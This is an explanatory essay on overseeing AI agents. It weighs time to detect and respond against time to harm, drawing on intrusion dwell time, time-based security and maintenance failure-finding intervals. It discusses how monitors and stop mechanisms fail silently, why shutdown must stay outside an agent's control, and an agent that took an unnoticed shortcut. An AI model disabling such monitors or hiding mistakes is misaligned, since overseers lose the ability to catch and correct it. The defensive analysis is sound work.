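# Time to detect versus time to harm: choosing how to oversee AI agents

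## What is being compared, and what are the ways to oversee an agent?

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, send messages or change records. Whoever assigns the task has to decide when to check the agent's work. Suppose one agent spends an evening drafting a report, which a manager will read the next day before anyone acts on it. A second agent works that same evening with credentials (passwords and access keys) that let it delete live data, meaning data that a running service depends on. Both make a mistake at six o'clock. A reviewer who starts at nine the next morning can still catch the mistake in the report before anyone acts on it, but by then the second agent may have deleted data the service needs.

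The review comes in time for the report, because the wrong figure has only been in a file overnight and the reviewer can correct it. It probably comes too late for the deletion, because customers may have met a broken service from a few minutes past six. The reviewer is just as careful in both cases, and the agents may be equally good at their work, but the mistakes differ in how long they take to do damage. Anyone who can estimate that delay, and the delay before somebody notices and stops the mistake, can use the two estimates to choose between watching an agent as it works, reviewing its work afterwards and checking its actions before they run.

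### Three times on one line

Here, a mistake is any action that the person responsible for the task would reject if they understood it, even if the result is acceptable. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and traces agents' failures to the "goal-plan-execution gap". A user states a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and software carries out the plan, and errors can occur at each step. In one case, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies, fly by fly, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, the final number fell within the permitted tolerance, and the laboratory found the fault only by reading how the agent had reached it. The mistake occurred when the agent took the shortcut, although nothing looked wrong then or in the output.

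Three durations start from such a moment or follow on from it.

- *Time to harm* runs from the mistaken action until its damage exceeds what the responsible person accepts, or until nobody can undo it any longer.
- *Time to detect* runs from the same action until a person or a monitoring program recognises it as a mistake.
- *Time to respond* runs from that recognition until somebody has stopped the damage and, where possible, repaired it.

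On a line drawn from left to right, the mistaken action stands at the left end. Time to detect is the first stretch, and time to respond continues from where it stops. Time to harm is a separate stretch above the line, with the same starting point. Oversight comes in time if the two lower stretches, laid end to end, finish before the upper one does:

time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

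Some invented numbers for the two agents illustrate the condition. The manager notices the wrong figure at 9.20, fifteen hours and twenty minutes after the agent wrote it, and corrects it in ten minutes. The report goes to a client at noon, eighteen hours after the mistake, so the correction is made with two and a half hours to spare. For the second agent, we can suppose that the disruption to the service exceeds what its owner will tolerate five minutes after the deletion, and that restoring the data from a backup takes half an hour. The morning reviewer is far too late, and even a colleague who sees the deletion immediately can't prevent the harm, because the restoration alone takes longer than five minutes.

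The time to harm depends on the action and its surroundings, and is a poor guide to how capable the agent is. If the drafting agent may send its report to the client without waiting for the manager, the time to harm falls from eighteen hours to however long the client takes to open the message. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* similarly classes summarising and scheduling as low-stakes work, and payments, deletions and sent messages as actions that nobody can reverse. The threshold of harm is also partly a judgement by the person responsible for the result. Five minutes without service may be a nuisance to a hobby site but intolerable to a hospital.

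The condition also assumes that somebody recognises the mistake. The *miss rate* of a form of oversight is the share of mistakes it fails to catch. A reviewer who had compared only the final fly speeds with the expected answer would have passed the work, and reviewing it faster would not have helped.

The comparison combines older engineering ideas and is not one author's established theory. Computer security has long measured dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a system before being detected. Reliability engineers schedule inspections for hidden failures, which nobody notices until someone needs the failed part. Vehicle safety uses the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. In writing on AI, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) comes close to the same comparison. It argues that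 live human oversight depends on how fast a system and its harms move relative to human attention and reaction, and that developers should specify the speed of failure, the severity of harm and the detectability of failure for each risk and each method of supervision. These are close to the quantities in the condition above. Getting from them to a rule for choosing among forms of oversight takes a further step of reasoning, which deserves scrutiny.

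### Three forms of oversight

A *check before action* holds a proposed action until a person, a rule or a program has approved it. If the check recognises a mistake, the action never runs and the time to harm never starts, so this form suits actions that do their damage at once. But it delays every action it covers, including harmless ones, and where a person does the approving, it constantly demands their attention. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without paying close attention to what they are approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic gave this figure while explaining why it had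 moved many customers to another arrangement. The figure does not establish carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic points out. But it suggests that users must stay attentive through many harmless requests to catch the rare bad one.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) cites a Singaporean government framework that would reserve human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set.

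*Live watching* is oversight while the agent works, by a person or a program able to interrupt it. The agent doesn't have to wait, and the time to detect can in principle be very short. But a human watcher has to pay attention for the whole run, and much of what appears on the screen is hard to use. Passi and Singh observe that builders can easily display a scrolling log of an agent's exchanges with outside tools, but that the log does little to help a user notice that the agent has retained false information from one of those tools. The watcher has to work out what matters while the agent carries on and its plan changes. Some systems are too fast for a person to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which engineers control with fixed limits because no driver could oversee it.

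A program can monitor an agent in place of a person, but this adds computing and engineering costs. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost an amount comparable to deploying the agents. The expense depends heavily on the design, though. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for rule-breaking model output at first added 23% to the computing bill. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. Those filters examine outputs for policy violations, which is a narrower job than judging an agent's whole course of action, so the saving may not fully carry over. And when a program raises an alert, a person often still has to judge it. The paper gives the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, where a reviewer must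 decide whether an agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. That requires knowledge of banking as well as the ability to sort alerts quickly.

*Later review* examines finished work or records, at the end of a task or at set intervals. It lets the agent run at full speed and lets the reviewer choose the hour, but a mistake made early in a long task waits at least until the review begins. Manheim and Homewood hold that reviewing past actions can correct failures only where somebody can reverse the action or sufficiently repair its consequences. Their example is bank fraud, which a bank sometimes discovers after the payment and still in time to reverse it. (Where reversal is impossible, a review may still teach the organisation how to prevent the next failure.)

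Reviewing an agent's work later also takes considerable attention, even when there is no rush. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user auditing their steps would have had to read a log of 7,230 words. Corrections add to the reviewing. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed programmers, some of whom felt they had to reread all of an agent's code after each correction because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

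The 17 experienced developers in these interviews, held in July and August 2025, rarely watched their agents live, and they discussed review after the fact more than any other form of oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because of task size. The developers split large jobs into small pieces that an agent finished quickly, so a glance during the run, or none, seemed enough. Splitting a job also lets developers review the work sooner, which shortens the time to detect without anyone having to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all used agents regularly, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these practices are elsewhere.

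The same developers also set limits beforehand. They wrote standing instructions, agreed plans with the agent, and in one case kept a list of things it must never delete. Passi and Singh call this steering and count it as a form of oversight. Steering relates to the three times differently from the other forms. Good instructions make mistakes rarer, and withholding a permission prevents some harmful actions, but neither alerts anyone when a mistake has occurred.

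### Why people leave agents unattended

People use agents largely so that they can do something else in the meantime. Passi and Singh remark that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise notes that a user who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, the software decides on permissions for the user, and safeguards examine actions before they run, so actions are still checked in advance but the user is free to leave. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the mode deliver about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. However, these customers may have differed from the rest to begin with, and the number of proposed changes does not measure their quality.

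Oversight habits also change with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its systems. Experienced users tended to stop approving each step, but they interrupted the agent more often. The top users let it run for more than forty minutes at a stretch. The frequent interruptions are compatible with the behaviour of the developers who hardly ever watched, because a user can interrupt an agent without watching it steadily. Dhanorkar and colleagues found people relying on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that was taking abnormally long, and a user who notices such a sign can check on the agent and interrupt it. This kind of oversight takes little effort, but it misses any mistake that leaves the run looking normal.

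The choice of oversight also depends on what will rely on the result. One developer in the interviews was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Both choices are reasonable under the condition above. A flaw in a throwaway prototype may never cause harm its owner cares about, but colleagues will build on the shared code and make decisions that depend on it.

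### Noticing a mistake and being able to stop it

The person or program that detects a problem may not be able to stop the agent. For example, a monitoring program may send a warning at three in the morning to someone who has to wake a manager before cutting off the agent's access. The time it takes to wake the manager and get them to a keyboard is part of the time to respond. Or a person may watch the agent through a screen that shows everything it does but has no controls. Unless that person can reach somebody with the power to act, there is no response, and the condition fails however early the detection came.

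Manheim and Homewood make this distinction in how they define their terms. Drawing on the literature about company boards, they say control requires both observation and the capacity for direct action, whereas oversight in their narrower sense can consist of observing others' activity, with or without intervening afterwards. The European Union's AI Act also lists the two abilities separately for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, on human oversight, says the people in charge must be able to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies. Two separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding or reversing the system's output, and intervening in its operation or bringing it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

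Passi and Singh point out that a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. The agent must also be unable to disable the button, so the Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. Its report also describes milder measures to take before a full stop, such as slowing the agent's use of tools or blocking access to sensitive resources. A supervisor who only suspects a problem can order these without abandoning the task. Correcting an agent mid-task may not save time. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

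Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. It may have sent messages or deleted records, and a second agent may already be working from the altered data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore includes reversal in what it calls interruptibility, alongside pausing, redirecting and stopping. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reverting the agent's effects. That may be the organisation using the agent, the company supplying the platform, or both. If a user can halt an agent but must ask the platform's operator to restore the data, the time to respond includes both the wait for the operator's reply and the restoration.

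## What does computer security know about intruders who stay unnoticed?

Companies that investigate computer network break-ins have measured *dwell time*, the interval between an intruder's entry and detection, for well over a decade. The best-known figures come from M-Trends, an annual report by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Each year's figure is the median dwell time in days, according to Security Intelligence.

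Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the firm's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Espionage went unnoticed for much longer, with a median of 122 days, and so did North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant thinks the number of these long cases probably explains the overall rise. The victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of investigations, up from 43% a year earlier. An outsider, such as the police, alerted the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%.

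Before this rise the median had fallen a long way. The figures below are Mandiant's, as Intelligent CIO Europe, SecurityWeek and Security Intelligence reported them over the years. (The value for 2021 covers fifteen months, from October 2020.)

| Year | Median dwell time in days |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2017 | 101 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
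| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The time to detect intruders fell about thirtyfold, from 416 days to 14. We can't tell from these numbers whether defenders stopped the intruders before they did any damage, because that also depends on how long the intruders needed to do it.

### Protection that outlasts detection and reaction

Winn Schwartau, an American writer on security, made such a comparison in a method he called time-based security, which Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, date to 1999. Schwartau argues that nobody can say how strong a firewall is, because attackers keep finding new ways round it, but that anyone can measure time. Banks judge a vault by how long a torch of a given temperature needs to burn through it. The vault is good enough if it holds for longer than the bank takes to notice the burglar and respond:

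protection time > detection time + reaction time

Schwartau applies this to a jewellery shop whose window gives way to one blow of a hammer. The protection time is zero. The alarm detects the blow within a second, and the robbers reckon that they have two minutes before the police arrive, which gives them 121 seconds in all. This is the *exposure time*. In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau treats it as the measure of the greatest risk to a network, since it is how long an intruder can do damage unhindered. He writes the formula for the case of no protection at all. If a barrier does hold for a while, the exposure time is whatever shortfall remains:

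exposure time = detection time + reaction time − protection time

In his example of an attack on a computer network, monitoring software detects the attack 10 seconds after it starts. Notifying somebody on duty takes 2 minutes, that person needs 5 minutes to get to a keyboard, and the repair takes another 2. Detection and reaction take 9 minutes and 10 seconds in total, and the network is exposed for all of that time if nothing delays the attacker. A further password that delayed the attacker by 4 minutes would reduce the exposure to 5 minutes and 10 seconds. A barrier that held for 10 minutes would eliminate it, with 50 seconds to spare.

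Most of those nine minutes are reaction. Software twice as fast would save 5 seconds, while a person already at the keyboard would save 5 minutes. Schwartau calls reaction the most critical component and says that organisations overlook it completely. He reports that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday. The repair can take 2 minutes only if the victim has something to restore from. Mandiant found ransomware groups (criminals who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment) systematically destroying backups in 2025. An agent could destroy backups by accident if its credentials give it access to them as well as to the live data.

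Farhang and Grossklags use a hijacking to illustrate slow reaction. In February 2014 an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot seized his own flight and told ground control he was heading for Geneva, so the authorities knew about the hijacking while the plane was in the air. It still landed at 6.02 without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not operate before eight on weekday mornings.

Schwartau's inequality has the same form as the condition for timely oversight of an agent, with protection time in place of time to harm. Time to harm can be slightly longer than protection time, because the shop's protection ends when the glass breaks, but its owner might tolerate the loss of one ring. Farhang and Grossklags's definition of protection time is closer to time to harm, because it is the time an attacker needs to carry out the attack successfully.

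This difference matters for AI agents, which usually start inside the barrier. The owner has given the agent credentials, so nothing delays an action within its permissions, and the protection time in Schwartau's sense is zero. Schwartau leaves insiders out of his network example. He does ask his audiences how much damage somebody with unlimited access could do in 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the agent's owner faces the same question.

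### Breakout time and the 1-10-60 target

Intruders often start on an unimportant machine, such as an employee's laptop, while the valuable data are elsewhere. The security company CrowdStrike therefore measures *breakout time*, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another system in the network. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. The company describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year.

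Breakout time gives defenders a deadline. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) recommends a "1-10-60 rule": one minute to detect an intrusion, ten minutes to investigate it and an hour to remedy it. Done one after another, these steps take 71 minutes. The company had reported an average breakout time of 1 hour and 58 minutes the year before, so a team that met the target would have finished with 47 minutes to spare. Against the 2025 average of 29 minutes, the same team would have 18 minutes left for the hour-long remedy and would finish 42 minutes too late.

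The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one covers state-sponsored intruders as well as criminals. But criminal groups alone averaged more than nine hours in 2018, so their average has changed even more. CrowdStrike sells products for faster detection, so it has an interest in a demanding deadline. Few organisations were close to meeting it. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* summarises a 2019 survey for the company, which found that detecting, investigating and containing an incident took 162 hours on average, almost a week.

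Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks, for instance with a fake browser update, and then pass their access to a second group that carries out the more damaging attack. Mandiant found that the median time from first entry to hand-off fell from over 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred software during the break-in, whereas it used to sell its access afterwards on underground markets.

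The 22 seconds measure the time until the second group has a way in, not the time to harm, because the group can wait before using it. Mandiant therefore tells defenders to treat minor alerts as urgent and to clear up the infection before anyone from the second group starts working in the network by hand. A team that follows this advice may still act in time, even though no human could have reacted before the hand-off.

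Breakout time is also an imperfect stand-in for time to harm. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who trick employees over the phone, take over their accounts and copy data directly from online services. In one case, they stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. These thieves can reach the data without moving to a second system, so their thefts may have no breakout time. The 2019 averages also included only intrusions in which CrowdStrike had seen the intruder move on and could identify the group, so they left out intruders who were stopped on the first machine.

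### Why the median can fall when nobody detects faster

Mandiant's data are selective in a similar way. They include an intrusion only after somebody has discovered it and Mandiant has investigated it, so they contain no dwell time for an intruder nobody has found yet, however long that intruder has been there. They also probably miss small intrusions that a company clears up within the hour, since the company has little reason to call Mandiant. Public records are no substitute. Farhang and Grossklags found 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software in a database of publicly disclosed incidents, but only 150 of them, about 8%, came with an exact time to discovery.

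Better detection can raise the median time to detect an intrusion. In 2017 the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 to 175 days. Bisson (2018) quotes Stuart McKenzie, a vice president at Mandiant, who was disappointed by the rise but pointed out that investigators had uncovered more old intrusions, some of them active for several hundred days. Finding these intrusions was good for the victims, but it raised the median.

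Median dwell time can also fall because attackers finish sooner, even if victims are no better at detecting them. A ransomware attack normally ends with a message demanding money, and in 2025 the attacker was the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. That message ends the dwell time, but by then the criminals have usually encrypted or stolen the files. When Mandiant's overall median was 21 days, SecurityWeek reported a median of four days for ransomware in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

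A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose investigators handle nine intrusions in one year, with dwell times of 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90, 150 and 400 days. The median is 40 days. The next year brings nine intrusions with the same dwell times, plus six ransomware attacks in which the attackers reveal themselves after 4 days. The median falls to 15 days, even though defenders noticed nothing sooner and six more attacks caused serious harm.

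Changes in the mix of cases probably explain part of the historical decline in median dwell time. CISO MAG reports that Mandiant attributed the drop from 56 to 24 days in 2020 both to better detection and to a surge in ransomware and extortion, and the median alone can't separate the two. There is some evidence that detection did improve, since the median for intrusions that organisations discovered themselves fell from 57.5 days in 2017 to 50.5 in 2018, according to Intelligent CIO Europe. That is a much smaller improvement than the overall fall from 101 to 78. Changes in the mix can also raise the median. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%, so the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days doesn't necessarily mean that defenders have become slower.

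A median also doesn't show how long the longest cases last. In the year with a median of 21 days, 8% of Mandiant's investigations involved intruders who had been present for more than a year and a half. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access to a network, averaged 393 days in the 2026 edition. An average includes such cases but can misrepresent the typical one. In Farhang and Grossklags' 150 incidents, the average time to discovery was 198 days, but victims discovered about 72% of them sooner. A single six-year entry raises that average by about 13 days.

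Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, which limits what a later review can find out about long intrusions. If they discover an intruder on day 393, the logs from the first 303 days are gone, including the evidence of how the intruder got in. A reviewer of an AI agent's work has the same problem if the agent's mistake is older than the records.

### Deliberate hiding and ordinary-looking mistakes

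Intruders try to stay unnoticed. Mandiant describes some who clear system logs, disguise changes to files and hide on routers and similar devices that can't run ordinary monitoring software. An agent that misreads an instruction usually isn't trying to hide, and its log probably still contains the mistaken step, so mistakes should be easier to find than intruders. But a mistake made with valid credentials during an assigned task may look like the rest of the agent's work.

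Intruders who pass for ordinary users are therefore a closer comparison. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malicious software. The intruders used valid passwords and approved connections, and blended into normal activity. North Korean IT workers resemble an agent even more closely, because the employer has hired them and given them access, and they presumably spend much of each day doing the job. Their median of 122 days shows how long harmful activity can go unnoticed among legitimate work. But these workers set out to deceive their employers, so the figure would be a poor estimate for agents, and a better one has to come from incidents with agents.

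AI agents may also make intruders harder to find. In its threat-hunting work, CrowdStrike (2026) found that activity by AI agents triggers 2.5 times as many leads as activity by people, and that defenders have more trouble distinguishing malicious behaviour from expected agent behaviour. This suggests that software built to catch intruders will often flag agents that are working properly, and may miss an agent that has entered a wrong figure.

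### Dwell time beside time to harm

Dwell time starts when the intruder enters, and entry alone may do no damage. An intruder who stays for a hundred days may have stolen the data on the second day or the ninety-ninth. To judge whether detection came in time, we need to know when the theft happened, which is rarely recorded. Farhang and Grossklags found five incidents with an exact time from the initial break-in to the first removal of data. Four of these also have a definite time from the break-in to discovery.

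| Break-in | First data taken after | Discovery after | Discovery too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days | 13 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month | about 2 weeks |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year | about 10 months |

The first victim took ten days to detect the intruder, which is faster than Mandiant's median for 2025 but was still too late to prevent the theft. The last victim could have taken 50 days, more than three times that median, and still been in time. Farhang and Grossklags found that thieves take data before victims discover them, but they call this a very preliminary approximation, and four cases can't support a stronger claim.

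Other writers have reached similar conclusions from industry figures. Dark Reading's *Attacker Dwell Time Still Too Long, Research Shows* (2018) calculated that most organisations would have to discover intrusions at least 100 times faster to prevent most successful data breaches. The median dwell time was then 101 days, so they would have to detect intrusions in about a day. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* argues that dwell time "loses meaning" when an attacker can do damage within minutes of getting in.

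That argument is persuasive for fast thefts, where cutting dwell time from 14 days to 10 changes nothing for the victim. It is less persuasive for espionage, where the damage grows with every week of access. Catching a spy after 14 days instead of 122 prevents more than three months of further document theft, even if the first documents are already gone. Whether a given dwell time is short enough to be useful therefore depends on how quickly the harm builds up.

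## How do engineers set inspection times for failures nobody sees?

Unlike an intruder, who can do damage at any time after getting in, a smoke alarm with a dead battery harms nobody until there is a fire. The dead battery can go unnoticed for years, so maintenance engineers have worked out how often someone should check for failures like this.

### Hidden failures and multiple failures

Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, explain how United Airlines decided which maintenance tasks an aircraft needs. They divide an aircraft's functions into evident and hidden ones. The crew notices the loss of an evident function during normal duties, but not the loss of a hidden one. An engine's fire detector is active whenever the engine runs, but the crew can't tell a broken detector from a working one when there is no fire. The fire extinguisher is normally idle, so the crew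 learns whether it works only when they need it.

A hidden failure has no direct effect, but it makes a *multiple failure* more likely, which is a combination of failures with consequences that none of them would have alone. Nowlan and Heap give the example of two items that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given flight. If both work at take-off, the chance that both will fail during the flight is one in 10,000. If one has already failed unnoticed, the chance of ending up with both failed is one in 100, a hundred times as high, yet flights may go normally until the second item fails.

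Backup equipment is a common source of hidden failures. Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003), written by a maintenance manager at a Californian nuclear power station, describes two components, either of which can do the whole job. If no instrument shows whether each one is working, nobody sees the first failure, and the plant loses the function when the second component fails. An engineer who considers each failure alone will find that it has no effect, and may conclude that neither component needs maintenance. *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, a study by Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues from Airbus and a university in Toulouse, cites an estimate that up to 40% of the ways a modern industrial system can fail are hidden.

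An AI agent can cause a hidden failure by changing something that nobody will use for a while. Suppose an agent tidies a configuration file and accidentally switches off a database's nightly backup. The database still works, and the time to harm lasts until somebody first needs the backup, which may be tomorrow or in three years. A bug in code that runs only at the end of the year is also hidden, but the owner knows when the code will run and can schedule a review before then.

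No review date is certain to come before somebody needs the backup, but the owner can make the risk small by testing often. Suppose somebody needs to restore the database once every two years on average, and the need is equally likely to arise on any day. If the owner tests a restoration every 30 days, the mistake stays hidden for 15 days on average, and the chance that somebody needs the backup in that time is about 2%. With a yearly test, the chance is about 20%, because the first need often comes well before the two-year average.

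### Deriving the failure-finding interval

Engineers can't prevent hidden failures in most aircraft parts by replacing them before they get old. Nowlan and Heap report that 89% of the items United Airlines analysed had no age at which they began to wear out. If a part is as likely to fail in its first year as in its tenth, a new one is no safer than the old one. Where no other maintenance works, engineers schedule tests to find out whether the part has already failed. The time between these tests is the *failure-finding interval*.

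To choose the interval, engineers need to know how much of the time a regularly tested device is out of action. Suppose the device fails at a constant rate *r*, and engineers test it every *T* days and immediately repair any failure they find.

1. The device works just after a test. The chance that it fails before the next one is about *rT*, as long as *rT* is small.
2. A failure is equally likely at any point between the tests, so on average it happens halfway through. The device then stays dead for the remaining *T*/2 days.
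3. The expected dead time per interval is *rT* × *T*/2. Dividing by the length of the interval, *T*, gives the share of time for which the device is dead.

share of time out of action ≈ rT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, reach the same result by averaging the probability that the device has failed over the whole interval. The approximation slightly overstates the dead time. Nowlan and Heap consider a hidden function that fails once in 2,000 hours on average, with a test every 500 hours. The formula gives 12.5% dead time, while the exact figure is 11.5%. (Nowlan and Heap use a different shortcut and get 11%.)

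The rate *r* is one divided by the mean time between failures. If we decide how much dead time to tolerate and solve for *T*, we get the formula in the RCM Handbook, a guide to this type of maintenance:

failure-finding interval = 2 × mean time between failures × tolerated unavailability

Unavailability here is the share of time the device is out of action. Tractian's *Failure Finding Interval (FFI)*, a software vendor's glossary page, applies the formula to a gas detector that fails on average once every 8,000 hours and is allowed to be unavailable 5% of the time. The interval is 2 × 8,000 × 0.05, or 800 hours. The 5% is an average, because the chance that the detector has failed rises from almost zero just after a test to nearly 10% just before the next one. Keeping that chance below 5% at all times requires testing about twice as often.

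### A monitoring program that fails silently

An agent's overseer can also fail unnoticed. Suppose a monitoring program stops an agent when it detects a mistake. About once in 500 days the monitor fails silently, for example because a password expires and it can no longer read the agent's log. It then raises no alerts, just like a working monitor when the agent is doing nothing wrong.

Suppose also that the agent makes a mistake that the monitor needs to stop every 20 days on average. The owner tests the monitor every 10 days by having the agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action and checking that the monitor stops it. The monitor is down for 10 ÷ (2 × 500) = 1% of the time, so it misses about one mistake in 100. Since 100 mistakes take 2,000 days, the monitor misses one about every five and a half years.

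The owner can also start from how often a missed mistake is acceptable and work back to the test interval. Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis*, a help page for maintenance software, lists the allowed average time between multiple failures as an input. If the owner can accept only one missed mistake every 10,000 days, the monitor can be down for 20 ÷ 10,000 of the time, or 0.2%. The interval is then 2 × 500 × 0.002, so the owner has to test every two days.

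The availability a device needs depends on what it protects against. According to Nowlan and Heap, engineers often aim for 95% where a multiple failure would not endanger anyone. For this monitor, that would allow 50 days between tests. Mechanics or crew test an aircraft's fire-warning system before every flight. The equivalent for an agent is to test the monitor before each long task, which may take little effort if a script can do it.

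The figure of 2,000 days is too low because it leaves out repairs prompted by a mistake. In the model that Lienhardt and colleagues use, the first emergency after a device fails reveals the failure, and somebody repairs the device. With their formula, a mistake occurs while the monitor is dead about once in 2,360 days. With no tests, this happens once in 520 days, because the monitor lasts 500 days on average, the next mistake arrives 20 days later, and the owner then discovers and repairs the failure.

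That works if people will notice a missed mistake. They will soon notice a fire even if no alarm sounds, but they may not notice a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. If nobody notices the missed mistakes, an untested monitor stays broken after its first failure and misses every later mistake. Regular tests are therefore more valuable for an agent's monitor than the formula for aircraft suggests.

### Tests that miss the fault or cause one

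The calculation assumes that a test finds every fault. Kriescher (2025), a doctoral thesis on emergency shutdown valves, stresses that safe operation requires an effective test as well as a suitable interval. A common test of a monitoring program, checking that it is still running, can miss serious faults. The program may have lost access to the log, or it may detect a mistake but send the warning to an employee who has left.

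Suppose the test every 10 days finds 80% of the monitor's faults, and only a thorough yearly test finds the rest. The faults that the frequent test can find leave the monitor dead 0.8% of the time. The others occur once in 2,500 days on average but last about half a year, which adds roughly 7% and brings the total to nearly 8%. Running the frequent test daily would barely reduce that total, but running the thorough one monthly would cut it to about 1.4%. A thorough test covers the whole chain, from a mistaken action to someone stopping the agent. An owner can test human reviewers in a similar way, by planting mistakes for them to find.

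A test can also leave the device in a failed state, and Bentley's software has a separate input for this. For example, an engineer may silence the monitor's alerts during a test and forget to switch them back on. If this happens in one test out of 200, the monitor is not working for an extra 0.5% of the time, however often the engineer tests it. To keep the total at 1%, the engineer would have to test every 5 days instead of every 10.

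Repairs take time as well. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a safety valve in an undersea well that operators test every six months. Repairing it takes a month because they have to hire a rig. By the formula above, the valve has an undetected failure about 1.75% of the time, and repairs put it out of action for almost another 0.6%. The operators know when the valve is awaiting or under repair, so they can shut the well until it is fixed. The owner of an agent can also pause it while someone repairs the monitor. If the agent keeps working, the repair time counts as time without protection.

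Another remedy is to make the failure evident. Nowlan and Heap note that instruments can make many hidden functions evident, and an agent's monitor could likewise send a short message every hour to show that it is still reading the log. But the indicator can fail too, so somebody has to notice when the hourly message doesn't arrive. MathPages, a website on mathematics, works through the example of a protection system with warning lights. Checking the lights' circuits every 1,000 hours makes that system safer than checking the protection itself every 150 hours, because working lights reveal a fault on the next mission.

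### Early signs and the P-F interval

Some failures have early signs. On certain engines, the turbine blades become loose in their mounts well before they break off. The crew notices nothing because the engine still runs normally, but a mechanic can check for loose blades by turning the turbine slowly and feeling them with a probe. Nowlan and Heap call such a sign a *potential failure* and the loss of the function a *functional failure*. The time from the first detectable sign (P) to the functional failure (F) is the *P-F interval*.

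Inspections have to be closer together than the P-F interval. Suppose a crack takes 60 days to grow from barely visible to dangerous, and a mechanic looks every 90 days. A crack that appears the day after an inspection can cause a failure four weeks before the next one. If the mechanic looks every 30 days, the first inspection after the crack appears leaves at least 30 days to replace the part. Whatever remains of the P-F interval after an inspection has to be long enough for the response:

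time between inspections + time to respond < P-F interval

This resembles the condition for timely oversight, except that the P-F interval starts at the first visible sign, whereas the time to harm starts at the mistake. If an agent's mistake shows no sign for months and then becomes visible two days before it causes harm, those two days determine how often somebody has to look.

The usual rule is to inspect at half the P-F interval. An article on Reliabilityweb, a maintenance site, explains that this can be too seldom when the consequences are serious, because an inspector may overlook the sign and would have only one or two chances to see it. The article recommends a formula from the US Navy's air arm. If each inspection catches the sign with probability *d*, the chance that *n* inspections all miss it is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The engineer chooses *n* so that this chance is acceptably small, then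 divides the P-F interval by *n* to get the time between inspections.

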